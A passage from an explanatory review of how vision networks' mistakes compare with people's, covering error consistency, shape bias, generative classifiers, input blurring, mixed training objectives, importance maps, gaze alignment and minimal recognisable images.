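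The ordinary networks also made very similar mistakes to each other, even when their designs differed. The 2021 study suggests that they learn the same shortcuts from the same photographs. If so, two networks of the same design, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on stylised ones, should agree less than two networks of different designs trained on the same photographs. The study reports evidence for this. Agreement between networks may therefore mean little, because a feature that ten networks use may simply be one that helps them classify ImageNet images.

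### Classifying with an image generator

The classifiers in the benchmark learned to choose the right label or description for a picture (discriminative training). Image generators learn to produce pictures that match a description (generative training). Some vision scientists think the brain recognises things partly by using a model of how images arise, so it would be important if generative training produced more human-like mistakes.

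Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, found a way to test generators on the same images. For a diffusion model such as Google's Imagen, the procedure has four steps:

1. Add random noise to the test image.
2. Have the model remove the noise, guided by the description "a bad photo of a dog".
3. Do the same for each of the other categories.
4. Choose the category whose reconstruction is closest to the original image.

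The model measures how close each reconstruction is to the image by summing the squared differences between their pixels and averaging over different amounts of noise. If two pixels in the image have values of 0.9 and 0.1, a "dog" reconstruction of 0.8 and 0.2 has an error of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A "truck" reconstruction of 0.5 and 0.5 has an error of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the model classifies the image as "dog".

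Imagen's error consistency with people was 0.31, compared with 0.28 for CLIP and 0.26 for ViT-22B. Its shape bias was 99%. Two other generators, Stable Diffusion and Parti, had shape biases of 93% and 92%, but their error consistencies were only 0.26 and 0.23. Jaini and colleagues suggested that learning to remove noise might lead a model to rely more on an image's coarse structure than on its texture. When they trained a ResNet-50 classifier on images with the same kind of noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%.

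The generators differed from the classifiers in many other ways, including their training data and image resolution. The version of Imagen in this test took images of 64 by 64 pixels, while most of the classifiers took 224 by 224.

### Blurring the input

Shrinking a picture removes its finest detail. An image 224 pixels wide can contain patterns of up to 112 cycles of light and dark across its width, but one 64 pixels wide can contain only 32. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested whether this loss could explain Imagen's results. They used an OpenCLIP vision transformer, an openly available version of CLIP with no generative training, and changed only its input images. In one condition, they shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again. In another, they applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel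 with a weighted average of its surroundings.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk and enlarged images | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring the input, without any retraining, closed more than half of the gap in error consistency between OpenCLIP and people and raised the network's score above Imagen's. Most other networks' error consistency also rose with blur up to some amount, then fell.

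A classifier with no generative training can make more human-like mistakes than Imagen when its images lose the same amount of detail. This greatly weakens the case that generative training made Imagen's mistakes human-like, but it doesn't prove that small images did. A direct test would compare versions of Imagen trained at different resolutions. Small images also can't explain the results of the other two generators. Stable Diffusion received images of 512 by 512 pixels and Parti images of 256 by 256, yet both had shape biases above 90%. Generative training remains a possible explanation for those scores. Neither model had higher error consistency than CLIP, so there is less to explain on that measure.

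The shape bias is higher because blur removes fine texture, and weaker texture is enough to raise the ratio. Wolff and colleagues explain the higher error consistency by how much detail people can make out in 200 milliseconds.

The explanation starts from the contrast sensitivity function, which describes how well a person can see stripes of different widths. Sensitivity at each width is 1 divided by the faintest contrast at which the person can see the stripes, so someone who needs a contrast of 2% has a sensitivity of 50. People are most sensitive to stripes of medium width when they have plenty of time to look. When the stripes appear only very briefly, sensitivity falls more for fine stripes than for broad ones, and the curve of sensitivity against width comes to resemble the effect of a blur.

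The best blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. By the formula for a Gaussian filter, it preserves 85% of the contrast of a pattern with 8 cycles across the image, 53% at 16 cycles and 8% at 32. Wolff and colleagues also compared blurs of different widths with published measurements of human sensitivity, and a standard deviation of about 2.5 pixels again matched best. When they filtered the images with the human sensitivity curve instead, error consistency was 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur. On this account, the people and the unblurred network were working from different information when given the same image files.

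The match is less exact than it sounds. The comparison gave broad patterns much more weight than fine ones, because photographs contain more contrast at coarse scales, so it is a weak test of the finest detail. The blur also removes most of the contrast in the band that people relied on in the noise tests described earlier, although those participants had unlimited time. Wolff and colleagues chose the amount of blur on the same benchmark they used to report the improvement.

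Some of the improvement may also come from lower accuracy. Blur reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's, which allows a higher kappa. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest error consistency any classifier could reach on this benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and that this maximum falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. To separate the effect of blur from that of accuracy, an experimenter could lower the network's accuracy to 72% in another way, such as removing some of the images' coarse detail, and check whether its mistakes become equally human-like.

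### Mixing generative and discriminative training

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) addressed the question about training more directly by keeping the design and the training data the same. The study used a type of network whose scores for the labels also determine the probability it assigns to the image itself. That probability is proportional to the sum of e raised to the power of each score. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 give a sum of 152, while scores of 2, 2 and 2 give 22, so the network assigns the first image about seven times the probability of the second.

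Training then has a discriminative goal, to give the correct label the highest score, and a generative goal, to make real photographs more probable than images produced from the network's own scores. A number, α, sets the balance between them, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). The researchers trained 11 networks across this range and compared them with people on six kinds of test, including error consistency, shape bias and judgements of how glossy a surface looks.

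On every test, the best network had an intermediate α, between about 0.3 and 0.8. Shape bias rose with α and reached almost 70% in the best mixed networks. Generative training can therefore increase shape bias even when nothing else changes, which supports part of the claim weakened by the blurring experiment. But the mixed networks' error consistency remained below that of Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which were trained on far more varied pictures and on text.

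The results at the generative extreme aren't surprising, because a network with an α of 1 never learns to connect images with labels. Comparing an α of 0 with the mixtures is more informative, and it shows that a generative component did help. It's harder to say how close any of these networks came to people. Chang Ortega and colleagues report agreement between people of about 0.39 on this benchmark, while Wolff and colleagues report 0.43, so percentages of the human level from the two studies aren't comparable.

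### Levels of distortion and coarser labels

An average over the whole benchmark can hide large differences between easy and hard images. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore regrouped its conditions by how hard they were for people. They converted each person's accuracy, p, to ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The difficulty score is

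score = (mean for altered images − mean for clean images) / standard deviation for clean images

If accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the converted mean falls from 2.94 to 1.39. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the score is −3.9. The images fell into four groups by score: about as easy as clean images, mildly distorted, severely distorted, and no longer recognisable to people. The researchers left out the last group when comparing networks, because people who are guessing have no consistent pattern of mistakes for a network to match.

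They also measured how often two observers choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. Error consistency ignores which wrong label each observer chose, so if a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls the same cat a truck, that counts as agreement.

| Distortion | Closest to people | Furthest from people |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Vision-language models and convolutional networks | Vision transformers trained only on images |
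| Severe | Vision-language models and vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

With severe blur or noise, convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. This fits earlier evidence that they depend on fine local patterns, which these distortions destroy. The weak result for transformers on mildly distorted images is harder to interpret. They were often more accurate than the other networks, which lowers the highest kappa they could reach. Xu and colleagues also note that the designs' results could differ partly because the networks were trained differently.

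They conclude that no network approaches the agreement between people. Wolff and colleagues' result of 0.37 against 0.43 looks much more favourable, but the network that achieved it received blurred images, and the score averages over all the distortions. Repeating the comparison at each level of difficulty with blurred input would show whether the improvement holds for both mild and severe distortion.

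CLIP and similar models do less well on another measure of human likeness. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 broad categories instead of 1,000. To make the categories, they took an existing network's activations for all the photographs and found the main dimensions along which those activations varied. They then split the photographs at the midpoint of each dimension, so splitting along three dimensions produced eight categories.

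They compared the networks with about 4.7 million human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out, which can be used to estimate how similar people consider any two objects. Networks trained on as few as eight categories matched the pattern of similarities better than networks trained on the usual 1,000, and better than CLIP and DINOv3.

CLIP and AlexNet supplied the categories in the main experiments, so the new networks could have inherited some of their structure. But hand-made categories and broad groups from a dictionary-like hierarchy gave similar trends. The result doesn't conflict with Xu and colleagues' ranking, because the two studies measure different things. A network could match people's sense that a cat is more like a dog than a truck and still make mistakes people wouldn't, because it can't tell cats from dogs. The benchmark's 16 categories include both cats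 and dogs, so testing the coarsely trained networks on it would first require training a finer classifier on their activations.

### Comparing important regions

These measures don't show which part of an image led to an answer. To find out, researchers ask people to mark the parts they need, or record where people look, and compare the results with an importance map from the network. One common kind of map shows, for each pixel, how much a slight change to that pixel would change the score for a label.

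In a collection called ClickMe, people clicked on the parts of ImageNet photographs that they found most informative for recognising the object. The usual score is the rank correlation between the human and network maps of each location's importance, divided by the rank correlation between different people's maps. If the correlation is 0.3 between the network's maps and people's, and 0.6 between different people's maps, the score is 0.5.

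Fel and colleagues used this score in a 2022 study, *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, cite that study as evidence that networks' importance maps have become less like people's as the networks have become more accurate. One would expect the opposite if networks became more accurate by learning to use the same parts of objects as people. Among the mixed networks, the one with an α of 0.3 had the most human-like maps. Purely discriminative training produced scattered maps, and too much generative training made the maps less focused on the object.

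Christian and colleagues compared importance maps with eye movements. They trained four models to write captions, combining two kinds of image network with two kinds of text generator. One generator was a transformer, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from one word to the next. The models and 49 people each did one or both of two tasks with 200 photographs: describing the scene and saying what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The models' maps came from the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to each word.

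| Observer | Match with people's gaze, as a share of agreement between people | Similarity of maps across the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 89% | 0.75 |
| Vision transformer with LSTM | 81–83% | 0.77 |
| Convolutional network with transformer | 60–74% | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer with transformer | 47–57% | 0.35 |
| People | 100% | 0.66 |

The scores in the first column look high partly because people's gaze patterns correlated with each other at only about 0.25 to 0.27. The models with the best scores also had very diffuse maps that changed less between tasks than people's gaze did. A map that gives some weight to everything near the people in a photograph could score well without reflecting the task. Comparing each map with people's gaze on a different photograph would show how much of the score comes from general habits, such as looking near the centre.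 These models write captions, so their results may not apply to classifiers, but the same check is useful for both.

### Finding the smallest recognisable piece

People can look at a region without needing it, or need one that they don't think to click on. Removing parts of the image avoids both problems. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman and colleagues (2016) searched for minimal recognisable images, which are pieces of photographs that people can recognise but that become unrecognisable after any further small reduction.

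The search starts with a piece of an image that most people recognise. The experimenter makes several slightly smaller versions by cropping different sides or lowering the resolution, and shows them to participants who haven't already seen the object. Any version that most of them still recognise becomes the starting point for the next round. The search ends when no smaller version is recognisable to most participants.

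People's recognition often dropped sharply after a barely noticeable reduction of the image. Comparing the images just before and after the drop helps show what people relied on in that setting, because the crop must have removed something important, perhaps the tip of an ear or the place where two contours meet. The computer models in the study, which included convolutional networks of the time, did not show the same sharp drop.

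A network trained on whole photographs may do badly on tiny pieces because they are unfamiliar, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that it uses different parts from people. The size of the drop between the two images is a better comparison, provided the network recognises the larger one. Running the search separately for the network would also help, because its smallest recognisable pieces might come from different parts of the object, which a test using only people's minimal images would miss.

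### Same region, different features

An importance map shows which regions of an image matter, but not which features within those regions matter. If a person and a network both rely on a cat's head, their maps could match perfectly even though the person uses the outline of the ears and the arrangement of the eyes, while the network uses the texture of the fur.

Two observers can also have different maps but use the same feature. If one relies on the left ear and the other on the right, their maps will barely overlap, but both could be using the same pointed outline.

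To find out what matters within a region, an experimenter has to change its contents while leaving the rest of the image alone. For the cat's head, one version could smooth the fur but keep the contours, and another could bend the contours but keep the fur. Here are some invented results:

| Version of the head | Person's accuracy | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| Fur smoothed, contours kept | 88% | 45% |
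| Contours bent, fur kept | 50% | 85% |

These two observers have the same accuracy on the original images and could have identical maps, but they depend on different features of the head. The experiment should include the same changes to an unimportant region, such as the background, to check that editing artifacts don't cause the errors. It should also match the strength of the two changes as closely as possible.
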